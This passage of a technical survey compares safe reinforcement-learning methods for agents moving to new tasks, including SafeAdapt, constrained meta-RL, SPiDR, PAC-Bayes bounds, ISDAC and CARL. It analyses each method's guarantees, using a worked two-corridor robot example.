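$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\bigl(\max(\theta_i,\; \theta_{\text{source},i} - \alpha_i),\; \theta_{\text{source},i} + \alpha_i\bigr)$$

If a parameter started at 0.8 and may move by at most 0.1, an update that would take it to 0.95 is set to 0.9 instead. Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy reached during these updates is safe in the source task. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, complete labels, and a source policy that already passes the test.

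Their main experiments used Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The holes were in different places in the new task. The table gives averages over ten runs, all measured after training on the new task.

| Grid | Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4, standard | Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
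| 4 by 4, standard | EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 by 4, standard | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 by 8, diagonal | Ordinary fine-tuning | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 by 8, diagonal | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 by 8, diagonal | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on the small grid, the agent still made the safe choice in 88% of critical states, but only one episode in ten was safe, because a single wrong choice on its usual route is enough to make it fall. SafeAdapt prevented such falls completely on both grids, though on the larger one it somewhat reduced performance in the new task.

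SafeAdapt solves the problem of forgetting, which matters for a robot that will return to its old building. The theorem does not cover hazards that exist only in the new task. It doesn't limit how often the agent falls into the new holes while learning where they are, or guarantee safety in the first episode, when the agent still follows the source policy.

Anisimov and colleagues report the source policy's reward and success rate in the new task but not its safety. The results suggest that it was unsafe in at least one environment. In Poisoned Apple, the agent gains 1 for each good apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one. The source policy completed the new task every time with a score of $-0.04$. After adaptation, SafeAdapt also completed it every time, with a score of 0.96. The difference is exactly the penalty for one poisoned apple, so the source policy probably collected one in every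 run. In Frozen Lake, the source policy never reached the new goal, and its score of 0 doesn't show whether it fell into a hole or avoided the holes without finding the goal.

Keeping an agent safe in the old task can even prevent it from finding the best route in the new one. Suppose the robot can't tell the old building from the new one, and the left corridor always ends in a crash in the old building, while the right corridor always does in the new one. SafeAdapt would certify only policies that avoid the left corridor. In the new building, the robot would start by taking the right corridor and crash. It could then learn only to go the long way, although the left corridor is clear.

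### How much has to stay the same

All these methods depend on some similarity between the old task and the new one. A critic or shield trained on data from dry floors will underestimate the risk on a wet one. MESA can correct the error, but only with data from the wet floor. The table lists what must stay the same for each method's protection to work in the new task, and what its main safety results measure.

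| Method | What has to stay the same | What the main safety results measure |
|---|---|---|
| SQRL | The effects of actions, in states and with actions that pre-training covered | Failures over the whole of fine-tuning |
| Recovery RL | The environment from which the earlier data came | Successes relative to violations |
| MESA | The failure states, with dynamics similar enough to learn from a small dataset | Violations after the agent has used that dataset |
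| SAGUI | The expected cost of each action, with a budget at least as large | Cost over the course of training |
| Instinct networks | The hazards and how they appear to the sensors | Collisions added up over many episodes |
| SafeAdapt | The unsafe actions in each state | Safety in the old task |

None of these main results includes a separate failure rate for the first episode in the new task. Yang and colleagues come closest, with a measure called the safety jump-start that compares the cost in the first episodes with that of an agent learning from scratch, but their main results are curves over the whole of training. An overall failure rate can be low even when the agent fails often at the start. An agent that fell in each of its first ten episodes and never in the next 990 would have a fall rate of 1%.

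A critic trained on many tasks could protect the robot in the first episode. With data from both kinds of two-corridor building, it would estimate a crash probability of 0.5 for each corridor. If the threshold were 0.1, it would reject both, and the robot would go the long way from the start. But such a critic averages over tasks, as the prior term in PEARL+ does, so it would accept a corridor that is blocked in only 5 out of 100 buildings.

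## Is there one policy that is safe in every task the agent may meet?

A designer has to limit the expected cost in each kind of building separately to protect the robot in the 5 buildings out of 100 where the corridor is blocked. A policy that meets the limit in every task of a family is called simultaneously feasible. It makes a good prior policy because the agent can follow it without knowing which task it is in.

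Such a policy doesn't always exist, so methods that rely on one have to assume it. Ni and Kamgarpour call their assumption the simultaneous Slater condition. Unlike Slater's condition for one task, it requires a single policy $\pi$ and a single margin $\xi > 0$ that work for the whole family:

$$J_c^i(\pi) \le d - \xi \quad \text{for every task } i$$

In the building with a left corridor, a right corridor and a long way round, taking the long way satisfies this condition. It never leads to a crash, so with a budget of 0.05 the margin is 0.05. If the long way is closed and the robot can't wait at the entrance, the corridors are like the two buttons, one of which is harmful. Each kind of building has a policy that never crashes there, but any single policy crashes at least half the time in one of the two kinds.

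Checking tasks two at a time isn't enough to tell whether the condition holds. Suppose a building has three corridors, one of which is blocked, and the blocked corridor varies between buildings. Any two kinds of building share a clear corridor, but no corridor is clear in all three kinds. The robot's best option is to choose at random, and it then crashes a third of the time. With 25 corridors and one blocked, a random choice leads to a crash only 4% of the time, which satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.01.

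### Safe on average or safe in each task

Some methods that combine meta-RL with constraints limit only an average over tasks. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that arrive one after another. In each task, the agent starts from an initial policy and trains for $M$ steps with CRPO, an algorithm that raises the reward while the constraints hold and lowers the cost when they don't. A second algorithm then adjusts the initial policy and the learning rate for the next task. After $T$ tasks, the measure of safety is the task-averaged constraint violation:

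$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[J_c^t(\hat\pi_t) - d_t\bigr]$$

Here $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that CRPO returns at the end of task $t$. Khattar and colleagues prove that in the simplest case this average is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^2}$$

The term $D^2$ measures how much the tasks differ. It is the average KL divergence between the tasks' best policies and the single initial policy that is closest to them all. If the tasks are identical, $D^2$ is zero and experience from more tasks keeps lowering the bound, but if they differ, the benefit levels off.

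Like any average over tasks, this one can hide a very unsafe task. It also leaves out the prior policy, since $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy after $M$ steps of training.

The second algorithm's choice of initial policy can make the first episode more dangerous. The algorithm looks for a policy with a small KL divergence from the best policies of earlier tasks, which in the two-corridor building are "always left" and "always right". The average divergence from these is 0.69 for a robot that picks a corridor at random, and 3.0 for a robot that takes the long way 90% of the time and each corridor 5% of the time. The algorithm therefore favours the random policy, which crashes in half of its first episodes. The proof also requires the initial policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, since otherwise the divergence could be infinite. If a dangerous action is available at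 each of 100 steps and the minimum is 0.01, the agent has at least a 63% chance of taking it.

*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) combines MAML with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). In each training task, the agent takes several CPO steps from shared initial parameters. Training then changes the initial parameters to raise the average reward of the adapted policies, subject to a limit on their average cost. Each CPO step is the solution of a small convex optimisation problem, and Cho and Sun differentiate these solutions to calculate how a change in the initial parameters affects the adapted policies. The formula for updating the initial parameters constrains only the average cost, although a figure in the paper depicts the update as a search for a point that meets the constraints of all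 the tasks. The constraint also applies after adaptation, so it doesn't limit what the agent does in its first episode.

### Training against the worst task

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put a separate limit on the prior policy in every task:

$$\max_{\pi_0}\; \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[J_i(\pi_i)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c^i(\pi_0) \le d_i \;\text{ for every task } i$$

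Here $\pi_i$ is the policy the agent reaches by adapting $\pi_0$ to task $i$. As in MAML, only the reward after adaptation counts, but the cost now counts before adaptation as well, so the robot can no longer start by guessing. With a budget of 0.05, it may take each corridor at most 5% of the time in its first episode, and must take the long way at least 90% of the time.

To find a policy that meets all the limits, the algorithm picks the training task where the current policy exceeds its budget most, changes the policy to lower the cost in that task, and repeats. Suppose the robot starts by going left 40% of the time and right 20% of the time. The first steps make it go left less often, because it crashes most where the left corridor is blocked. Once the two crash rates are equal, the steps alternate between the two kinds of building. A kind that makes up 1% of the training tasks still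 determines the step if it has the largest violation, whereas an average over tasks, such as the prior term in PEARL+, would give it almost no weight.

In a new task, Xu and Zhu calculate the adapted policy with a formula instead of a series of gradient steps:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A_i(s,a) - u\,A_{c,i}(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

$A_i$ and $A_{c,i}$ are the reward and cost advantages in the new task, relative to $\pi_0$. The multiplier $u$ sets the weight on cost, and $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. For example, suppose the right corridor is clear, and the robot starts with a 5% probability of taking each corridor and a 90% probability of taking the long way. With $\eta = 1$ and $u = 0$, one update raises the probability of the right corridor to 75% and lowers that of the left one to 0.003%. The method is faster than earlier ones because the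 update needs so little computation. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing.

Xu and Zhu call their guarantee anytime safety. If the prior policy is safe in the new task, the first update produces a policy that is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The same holds for each later update, so every policy in the sequence is safe. The guarantee also covers the first episode, because training requires the prior policy to be safe in every task.

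Ni and Kamgarpour object that this guarantee assumes a known test task. The objection is serious because the formula requires the advantages in the new task, which in the two-corridor building show which corridor is clear. A robot that already has this information doesn't need to explore. If it has to estimate the advantages from its own episodes, the estimates can be wrong or missing. With a 5% chance of taking the right corridor in each episode, the robot has a 36% chance of never trying it in 20 episodes.

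There is also a tradeoff in the theory between strict safety and reward. If the limits hold exactly, the theorem compares the adapted policy with the best policy under a tighter budget. The budget shrinks by

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\alpha\,A_c\,R$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, $A_c$ is the largest cost advantage and $R$ depends on the task distribution. The first factor is 360 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 39,600 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Unless the other factors are tiny, the tighter budget is below zero and no policy can meet it. The theorem can instead compare the adapted policy with the true best policy, but the cost may then exceed the original budget by the same amount.

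The experiments covered six simulated environments, three with walking or running robots and three with collision avoidance or similar tasks. Xu and Zhu plotted the highest cost in any new task over 15 adaptation steps. This is the right measure for a guarantee about every task, since an average would hide a single unsafe one. The training plots are less informative about the first episode because they show the cost after one step of adaptation.

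### Starting with the safe policy and testing better ones

Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the agent knows the new task. Their method prepares a set of policies in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and then tries them out cautiously in the real task. The training phase works as follows:

1. The algorithm samples many tasks from the task distribution.
2. It selects a smaller set of tasks, the cover, so that nearly every sampled task is within a distance $\epsilon$ of one in the cover. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between their rewards, costs, transition probabilities or starting states.
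3. For each task in the cover, it learns a nearly optimal policy. These policies are the candidates. It records the reward and cost of each candidate in its own task.
4. It learns one safe policy $\pi_s$ that stays below the budget by a margin $\xi$ in every task in the cover, for instance by Xu and Zhu's method of training against the worst task. It records the reward and cost of this policy in each of them.

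One of the candidates should then be nearly optimal for the new task, but the agent doesn't know which, and most of the others may be unsafe there. It therefore mixes the candidate it is testing with the safe policy:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_s + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{candidate}}$$

At the start of each episode, the agent chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise, and follows that policy to the end. The testing phase works as follows:

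1. The agent picks the candidate with the highest recorded reward and sets $\alpha = 0$, so it follows only the safe policy.
2. After each episode, it compares its average reward and cost with the values that its records predict for the mixture.
3. If the difference is too large to be due to chance or errors in training, the new task is not like the candidate's own. The agent drops the candidate, picks the next one and returns to $\alpha = 0$.
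4. If the averages still match after enough episodes, it raises $\alpha$ and continues testing.

Even the episodes with $\alpha = 0$ can be informative. If the safe policy takes the robot over a floor that is more slippery than expected from the candidate's records, the agent can drop the candidate without ever following it. This doesn't help in the two-corridor building, because the long way gives the same result in both kinds of building.

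The first increase in $\alpha$ uses the safe policy's unspent budget, as OptPess-LP does. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the new value is

$$\alpha = \frac{\xi}{\xi + 2/(1-\gamma)}$$

where $2/(1-\gamma)$ is a generous bound on how much harm the candidate could do. A trip through the building is a single decision, so $\gamma$ can be 0, and a margin of 0.05 gives $\alpha = 2.4\%$. When the data match the predictions at this level, they also limit how harmful the candidate can be, which justifies a larger $\alpha$. Each later increase multiplies the odds of following the candidate by about 1.5, so $\alpha$ rises to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and passes one half after ten increases. (The printed formula for this growth appears to lack a factor of $\epsilon$, without which $\alpha$ would shrink.)

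The agent can need a very large number of episodes if it uses the thresholds from the proof. Suppose the robot will make a million trips and the confidence parameter $\delta$ is 0.001. It takes the long way for about 283,000 trips before $\alpha$ first rises above zero. If its first candidate then favors the blocked corridor, the robot needs about 74,000 more trips to drop that candidate, and crashes about 1,800 times during them. These crashes are within the budget, but a single one would reveal which corridor is blocked. The algorithm compares averages, so it doesn't use this information. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* trains an agent that acts on its current belief about the task, and an agent of this kind could stop after the first crash.

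### What the theorem promises

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses in the new task is feasible and the final one is also nearly optimal. The proof requires the simultaneous Slater condition, and it requires $\epsilon$ to be small compared with the margin:

$$(8L + 18)\,\epsilon \le \xi, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $L$ limits how much a policy's expected reward or cost can change per unit of distance between two tasks. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a margin of 0.5 requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0003. If tasks differ only in a slip probability between 0 and 0.5, the cover needs about 770 tasks.

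The probability that the guarantee holds is at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution. With $C = 10$, 95% confidence requires $\delta$ to be about 0.001. At that value, the algorithm begins by sampling 48 million tasks, which is only possible in a fast simulator.

The guarantee also doesn't quite apply to every task. The algorithm stops adding tasks to the cover once the cover leaves out at most a fraction $3\delta$ of the sample. With $\delta = 0.001$, a kind of building that makes up one in a thousand buildings may be missing from the cover, and the safe policy may be unsafe in those buildings. Training against the worst task can't prevent this, because it uses only tasks in the cover.

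The number of samples that the agent needs in the new task is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\xi^{-2}\,\epsilon^{-2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-5}\,C$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the accepted shortfall in reward, and $C$ is the size of a cover with precision $\xi\epsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. DOPE+, the most efficient of the methods without earlier training, has the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-1}S^2A$ in place of $C$. In a grid of 49 cells with four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is about 96,000, so earlier training helps if $C$ is well below 96,000. With a margin of 0.5 and an accepted shortfall of 1, a single slip probability between 0 and 0.5 gives a $C$ of about 500, and the agent needs roughly 190 times fewer samples than with DOPE+. If two parts of the floor have separate slip probabilities, $C$ is about 250,000, and earlier training no longer reduces the number of samples. Ni and Kamgarpour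 acknowledge that the training phase helps little when the tasks vary evenly in many ways.

This formula matches their lower bound, the one that grows with $\xi^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound also grows with $C$, because the agent must learn both which task it is in and how to behave there. The bound applies even to algorithms that don't explore safely, so in the families of tasks from their proof, safe exploration requires almost nothing extra once the agent has a policy that is safe in the whole family.

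### A test with ten grids

Ni and Kamgarpour ran DOPE+ and LB-SGD in a 7 by 7 grid where the goal gives a reward of 10 per step. Entering an unsafe cell in the third or fifth column incurs a cost of 10, and the cost budget is 1.5. The tasks differ only in how often the agent moves at random, with noise levels between 0 and 0.5, centred on 0.3. The best policy takes the fourth column, between the unsafe cells, when noise is low and follows the edge of the grid when noise is high.

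They also ran their own method and Xu and Zhu's on the same ten tasks. Both stayed within the budget, as DOPE+ and LB-SGD did. Their own method's regret, the total reward lost compared with the best feasible policy, was about 50% lower than that of the best alternative.

All the methods started from the same safe policy, so the experiment compares how quickly they improve but doesn't test how hard a safe policy is to find. Finding one was easy here because a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at every lower one, so Ni and Kamgarpour only had to solve the noisiest grid. But in the two-corridor example, neither kind of building is harder, and the best policy for each kind is the worst for the other.

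### Safety in the first real run

A robot trained only in a simulator faces a similar problem when it first moves in the real world. The real environment is a new task, and the simulator's friction, motor strength and other settings are never exactly right. Domain randomisation, a common remedy, varies these settings during training so that the policy learns to work in many simulated environments.

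As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, point out that a limit on the average cost over these environments doesn't ensure safety in the real one. They prove a bound on the difference:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[J_c^i(\pi)\bigr] + \frac{\gamma L_c}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{distance between simulated and real next states}\bigr]$$

$L_c$ measures how sharply the expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. The last term can't be calculated without data from the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with a penalty that depends only on simulations. At each step, it runs the same action in several simulators with different settings and measures how much their predictions disagree. The training cost becomes

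$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + w\,v(s,a)$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predicted next states and $w$ is a fixed weight. In one simulated run of a four-legged robot, the disagreement rose sharply at moments when the robot stumbled or flipped over. The penalty steers the policy away from such situations. The rest of the training is ordinary domain randomisation with any constrained learning algorithm.

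As and colleagues prove that a policy meeting the budget with this penalty also meets it in the real environment. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch. A designer can't verify the second assumption before the robot's first real run.

The right weight depends on how common the danger is, because the training constraint is still an average over simulators. Suppose the simulators show both kinds of two-corridor building equally often, and $v$ is the variance across simulators in whether the robot crashes. Entering a corridor then has an average cost of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so a weight of 2 gives a penalised cost of 1, the true cost of entering a blocked corridor. If the right corridor is blocked in only one simulated building out of 100, the average cost is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, so the weight has to be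 100 to give the same penalised cost. The penalty also doesn't correct errors that all the simulators share. If none of them includes wet floors, they can all make the same wrong prediction about a wet floor.

SPiDR nevertheless did well on real machines. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran them on the hardware in five trials for the car and ten for the robot. Domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomisation earned about the same reward. RAMU, an earlier robust method run with its default settings, followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed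 every trial without falling.

These trials measure pre-adaptation safety directly, on physical robots and from the first run, which few other experiments do. But the sample is small, and a policy that doesn't fall in ten trials could still have a true fall rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

SPiDR also stayed within the budget in all six simulated tests, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single simulator exceeded it in every one. In the race car task, the training simulator left out some effects present at test time, and SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint. So the penalty can help even when all the simulators leave something out, perhaps because it makes the policy more cautious in general.

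### Bounds for unseen environments

A designer can also gain confidence in a policy by testing it in many environments and calculating how well it will do in new ones. If a fixed policy fails in none of 300 randomly drawn buildings, its failure rate over all buildings is below 1% with 95% confidence. This calculation is invalid if the designer trained the policy on the same buildings, since the policy may be specialised to them.

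PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allows the same environments to serve for training and for the calculation. The designer trains a distribution over policies instead of a single one. A prior distribution comes from earlier training, and the new environments then change it into a posterior distribution. A common form of the bound is

$$\text{true success} \;\ge\; \text{measured success} - \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior}) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

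for $N$ environments and a confidence of $1-\delta$. The more the policies change in response to these environments, the more the bound subtracts. With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 5 and a confidence of 99%, a measured success rate of 95% gives a guarantee of about 87%.

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, apply this theory to robots that navigate indoors with a camera. The robot trains first in varied simulations and then, in the "lab" stage, in more realistic environments from the same distribution as the real ones. One policy pursues the goal, and a backup policy takes over when a learned safety value, based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, predicts an unavoidable collision. The lab stage produces the posterior distribution and the bound. The designer doesn't have to describe how the environments vary, which would be difficult for the layout of furniture in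 homes, for example.

The published summary of *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022) gives lower bounds of 70% to 90% on performance and safety in unseen environments. The method improved the bounds by 40% over earlier work with PAC-Bayes theory, and reduced safety violations in the lab stage by 4% to 77% compared with earlier methods. Hsu and colleagues also tested the policies and the bounds on a four-legged robot in real rooms. Even a 90% bound allows failure in one environment out of ten, while Wen and colleagues set a standard of one in a thousand for PEARL+. The bound is again an average over environments, so a robot could meet it and still fail every time in one kind of home.

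### When the family is too wide or too narrow

The bounds of Hsu and colleagues and the theorems of Ni and Kamgarpour apply to new tasks from the training distribution. A cost margin of $\xi$ also keeps a policy safe in tasks outside that distribution if they are within a distance of $\xi/L$ of a task in the cover. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a margin of 0.5 covers a distance of only 0.0026. If the robot slips 1% of the time in the nearest training task and 5% of the time on a wet floor, the distance is 0.04 and the guarantee no longer applies, though the policy may still be safe because $L$ reflects the worst case. Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the distribution to future work.

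Each task the designer adds to training makes the common safe policy more cautious or leaves it unchanged. The robot that takes the long way earns 6, although it could earn 10 in either kind of building if it knew which one it was in. Similarly, As and colleagues note that an agent penalised for entering areas where the simulators disagree may avoid some that are safe and offer high rewards.

A new task can also slow learning by shrinking the margin $\xi$, even if the common policy stays feasible in it. If the designer adds a kind of building where the long way is blocked, there may be no common safe policy. Training against the worst task would then keep replacing one violation with another. When their penalised problem has no solution, As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning safely online. A better simulator helps only if it rules out some tasks. Online learning has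 to start from a safe policy, so it helps only if one exists and the penalty was too pessimistic to allow it. The designer can also divide the family of tasks by something the robot can observe, such as a sign at the entrance, and let the policy respond to it.

The answer also depends on whether the policy can use memory. Ni and Kamgarpour consider only policies that choose an action from the current state, without memory of earlier steps. As and colleagues do the same for simplicity. They acknowledge that the best policy for a mixture of environments may need memory, and say their results extend to such policies. Suppose the long way is closed, but the robot can walk to a window, see which corridor is clear and return to the entrance. If the state records only the robot's position, a policy without memory behaves the same way at the entrance before and after the robot has looked. The robot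 can go back and forth forever, but if it enters a corridor, it is guessing which one is clear. A policy with memory can look once and take the clear corridor, which is safe in both kinds of building and earns the full reward of 10.

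## Can an agent stay safe by taking account of what it does not know about the task?

Looking through the window shows the robot for certain which corridor is clear, but evidence is usually weaker. Suppose the robot has a sensor at the entrance that identifies the clear corridor correctly 90% of the time. Before any reading, each corridor has a crash risk of 0.5. One reading in favour of the left corridor lowers its risk to 0.1, and a second reading that agrees lowers it to about 0.012 if the sensor's errors are independent. If the second reading disagrees, the risk returns to 0.5.

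With a limit of 0.05, the robot may enter the left corridor after two readings that agree, but not after one. Its position and the building are the same in both cases, and only its belief about which kind of building it is in differs.

Suppose the robot takes two readings, enters a corridor if they agree, and otherwise goes the long way. It then crashes in 1% of its first episodes in both kinds of building, so this policy is simultaneously feasible with a budget of 0.05. It earns 9.18 on average, while a robot without a sensor can't earn more than 6.

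### Belief as part of the state

Li, Tang and Azizan, in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, treat safety as a property of the physical state $x$ and the belief $b$ together. They call this pair the information state. The agent faces one task $z$ throughout an episode and doesn't know which. After each action $a$, it observes the reward, the next state and whether that state is safe. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

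$$b'(z) = \frac{O_z(o \mid x, a)\, b(z)}{\sum_{\bar z} O_{\bar z}(o \mid x, a)\, b(\bar z)}$$

Here $O_z(o \mid x, a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in task $z$. For the sensor's first reading, the formula gives $0.9 \times 0.5 / (0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5) = 0.9$. The information state keeps everything in the agent's history that matters for its decisions, so an agent that acts on this pair can do as well as one that acts on the whole history.

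The safety value $Q_h(x, b, a)$ is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the task. For the safest possible policy, it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the situations that may follow it:

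$$Q_h(x, b, a) = g(x)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_h(x', b')\bigr], \qquad V_h(x, b) = \max_a Q_h(x, b, a)$$

The factor $g(x)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't. The equation resembles the one used for a probabilistic shield, except that it depends on the next belief as well as the next physical state.

This makes gathering information valuable without an added bonus. Suppose the long way is closed and the robot must enter a corridor after at most one reading. Entering at once has a safety value of 0.5. Taking a reading first has a safety value of 0.9, because the robot will then have a belief of 0.9 in one of the corridors. If the robot could wait forever, waiting would have a safety value of 1. The safety value does not measure progress, so the method needs a separate reward to get the robot across.

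The equation is awkward to learn from. A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies it, so a learning algorithm could settle on the conclusion that every action ends in disaster. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q_{h,\gamma_h}(x, b, a) = g(x)\,\Bigl[(1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{h,\gamma_h}(x', b')\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The discounted version has exactly one solution. Each pass of the calculation multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$, so repeated passes converge to the solution from any starting guess. If the episode has a chance of $1-\gamma_h$ of ending after each step, the discounted value is the probability that it ends before any violation. For any fixed policy, this value approaches the original safety value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

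The discount makes distant dangers look smaller, as it does in SQRL's safety critic. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a crash that is certain to happen at step 10 gives a safety value of 0.10. The same crash gives 0.63 at step 100 and 0.993 at step 500. An agent that accepts any action with a value above 0.99 could therefore take one that guarantees a crash 460 steps later.

The safety value is also an average over tasks, weighted by the belief, so it can be high even when a rare task is dangerous, and the prior term in PEARL+ has the same problem. If the right corridor is clear in 99 buildings out of 100, a robot with a safety threshold of 0.95 may enter it without taking a reading, even though one reading suggesting that the corridor is not clear would lower the safety value from 0.99 to about 0.92 and stop the robot. Li and colleagues require safety with high probability "under the task distribution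 and the policy", so their definition allows such failures if they are rare enough.

### Two actors and an override

An agent can't calculate the exact belief in most realistic problems, because there are too many possible tasks. The practical algorithm, Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC), uses an encoder like PEARL's instead of the exact belief. ISDAC samples the latent task variable at every step, rather than once per episode as PEARL does, so new evidence can affect the next action.

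ISDAC trains two policies, each with its own critic. The task actor pursues the reward. The safety actor ignores the reward and picks the action with the highest safety value. At each step in a new task, the agent does the following:

1. It draws a value of the task variable from the encoder's current distribution.
2. The task actor proposes an action.
3. If the safety critic gives this action a value below $1-\delta$, for a small number $\delta$, the safety actor's action replaces it.
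4. The agent acts, and the result joins the data that the encoder uses at the next step.

During training, a Lagrange multiplier also penalises the task actor for proposing actions that the safety critic rates as low in safety, so the override should be needed less over time. ISDAC trains two copies of each critic and uses the lower estimate, which makes the safety check more cautious. The encoder learns from the errors of both kinds of critic, so the task variable must encode information about danger as well as reward. All the networks stay fixed in the new task.

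The theorems assume an exact belief, but the learned version is less accurate and also hides the encoder's uncertainty from the safety critic. The critic receives only a single draw of the task variable, so it has the same problem as the policy in PEARL+. A draw that represents a clear left corridor can come from a robot that has just driven through it or from one with no information about the building, and the critic must assign both the same safety value for going left. If most of its training data come from robots that have already identified the building's layout, that value will be close to 1, and the override won't stop a robot that hasn't.

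An exact belief of 0.5 would block both corridors. The encoder's bell curve can't represent this belief properly, since it would need a separate peak for each kind of building. Drawing a new value at each step is also a problem, because a robot that waits at the entrance will eventually draw one that makes some corridor look safe. The critic could take the degree of uncertainty into account if it received the mean and variance of the encoder's distribution instead of a value drawn from it.

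### Two tests with a speed limit

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. In one experiment, the robot had to run as fast as possible either forwards or backwards, with a speed limit of 6.0. In the other, which had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1.5. When the target was above 1.5, the robot had to give up some reward to stay safe.

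ISDAC was compared with PEARL and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty on expected cost. Over three random seeds, PEARL earned high rewards but had severe violations. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations, but still well above zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero in both experiments while earning competitive rewards. It did about as well as PEARL at low target speeds, but gave up reward at high ones to respect the limit.

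Li and colleagues left earlier safe meta-RL methods, including Xu and Zhu's, out of the comparison. They say they couldn't get these methods to perform well enough with the number of interactions they allowed, perhaps because the methods need more data. The results therefore show an improvement over PEARL with and without a penalty, but not over methods designed to keep the prior policy safe.

The experiments also do not test the central idea. The tasks differ only in their rewards, and all of them have the same speed limit and robot physics. A robot that stands still is safe in every task, and a safety critic could learn when the robot is about to break the limit without any information about the task. The agent's belief about the task matters here only for choosing a direction or a target speed. Testing whether it matters for safety would require tasks in which the same speed is safe on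 one floor and unsafe on another.

The published measure is the number of unsafe steps in a test episode, plotted against training progress. A violation in the first few steps, while the encoder still relies on its prior, counts the same as one at the end, so violations before the agent has gathered any data are not reported separately.

### Caution from several models

An agent can also make several predictions about a new task at once. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares this with a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and turns wide until she knows how it handles. The paper's method, CARL, first trains an ensemble of three to five neural networks in varied environments where failures do no harm. Each network predicts the next state and the probability of a catastrophe, such as a collision.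 The networks don't receive as input the property that varies between environments, such as the width of the car.

In the new environment, CARL plans ahead by trying out many sequences of actions in these networks. It gives each sequence $A$ the score

$$R(A) - \lambda \sum_{i} \frac{\text{number of models that predict a catastrophe at step } i}{\text{number of models}}$$

where $R(A)$ is the average predicted reward. A model counts as predicting a catastrophe if it gives it a probability above 0.5. The weight $\lambda$ is 10,000 times the number of models, so a single warning from a single model at one step costs 10,000 points. For comparison, the best rewards in the HalfCheetah experiment were around 1,400. CARL therefore avoids any plan that draws a warning if it can find one that doesn't. It carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. As data from the new environment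 arrive, the networks continue to train and their predictions become more precise.

A second version of CARL has no catastrophe signal. It scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards, so it avoids danger only when danger lowers the reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL in environments beyond the range of its training:

- In a driving task, the training cars had widths from 0.05 to 0.1, and the widest test car was 0.2. The car had to turn right without touching the edge of the road. At the largest width, the version with the catastrophe signal was the only method that managed the turn, and the others hit the edge in nearly every iteration.
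- HalfCheetah had to run with a front foot that no longer worked, after training with other joints disabled. The same version earned around 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. The same kind of model without the caution earned nearly 1,200, and the version based on low rewards earned 750.
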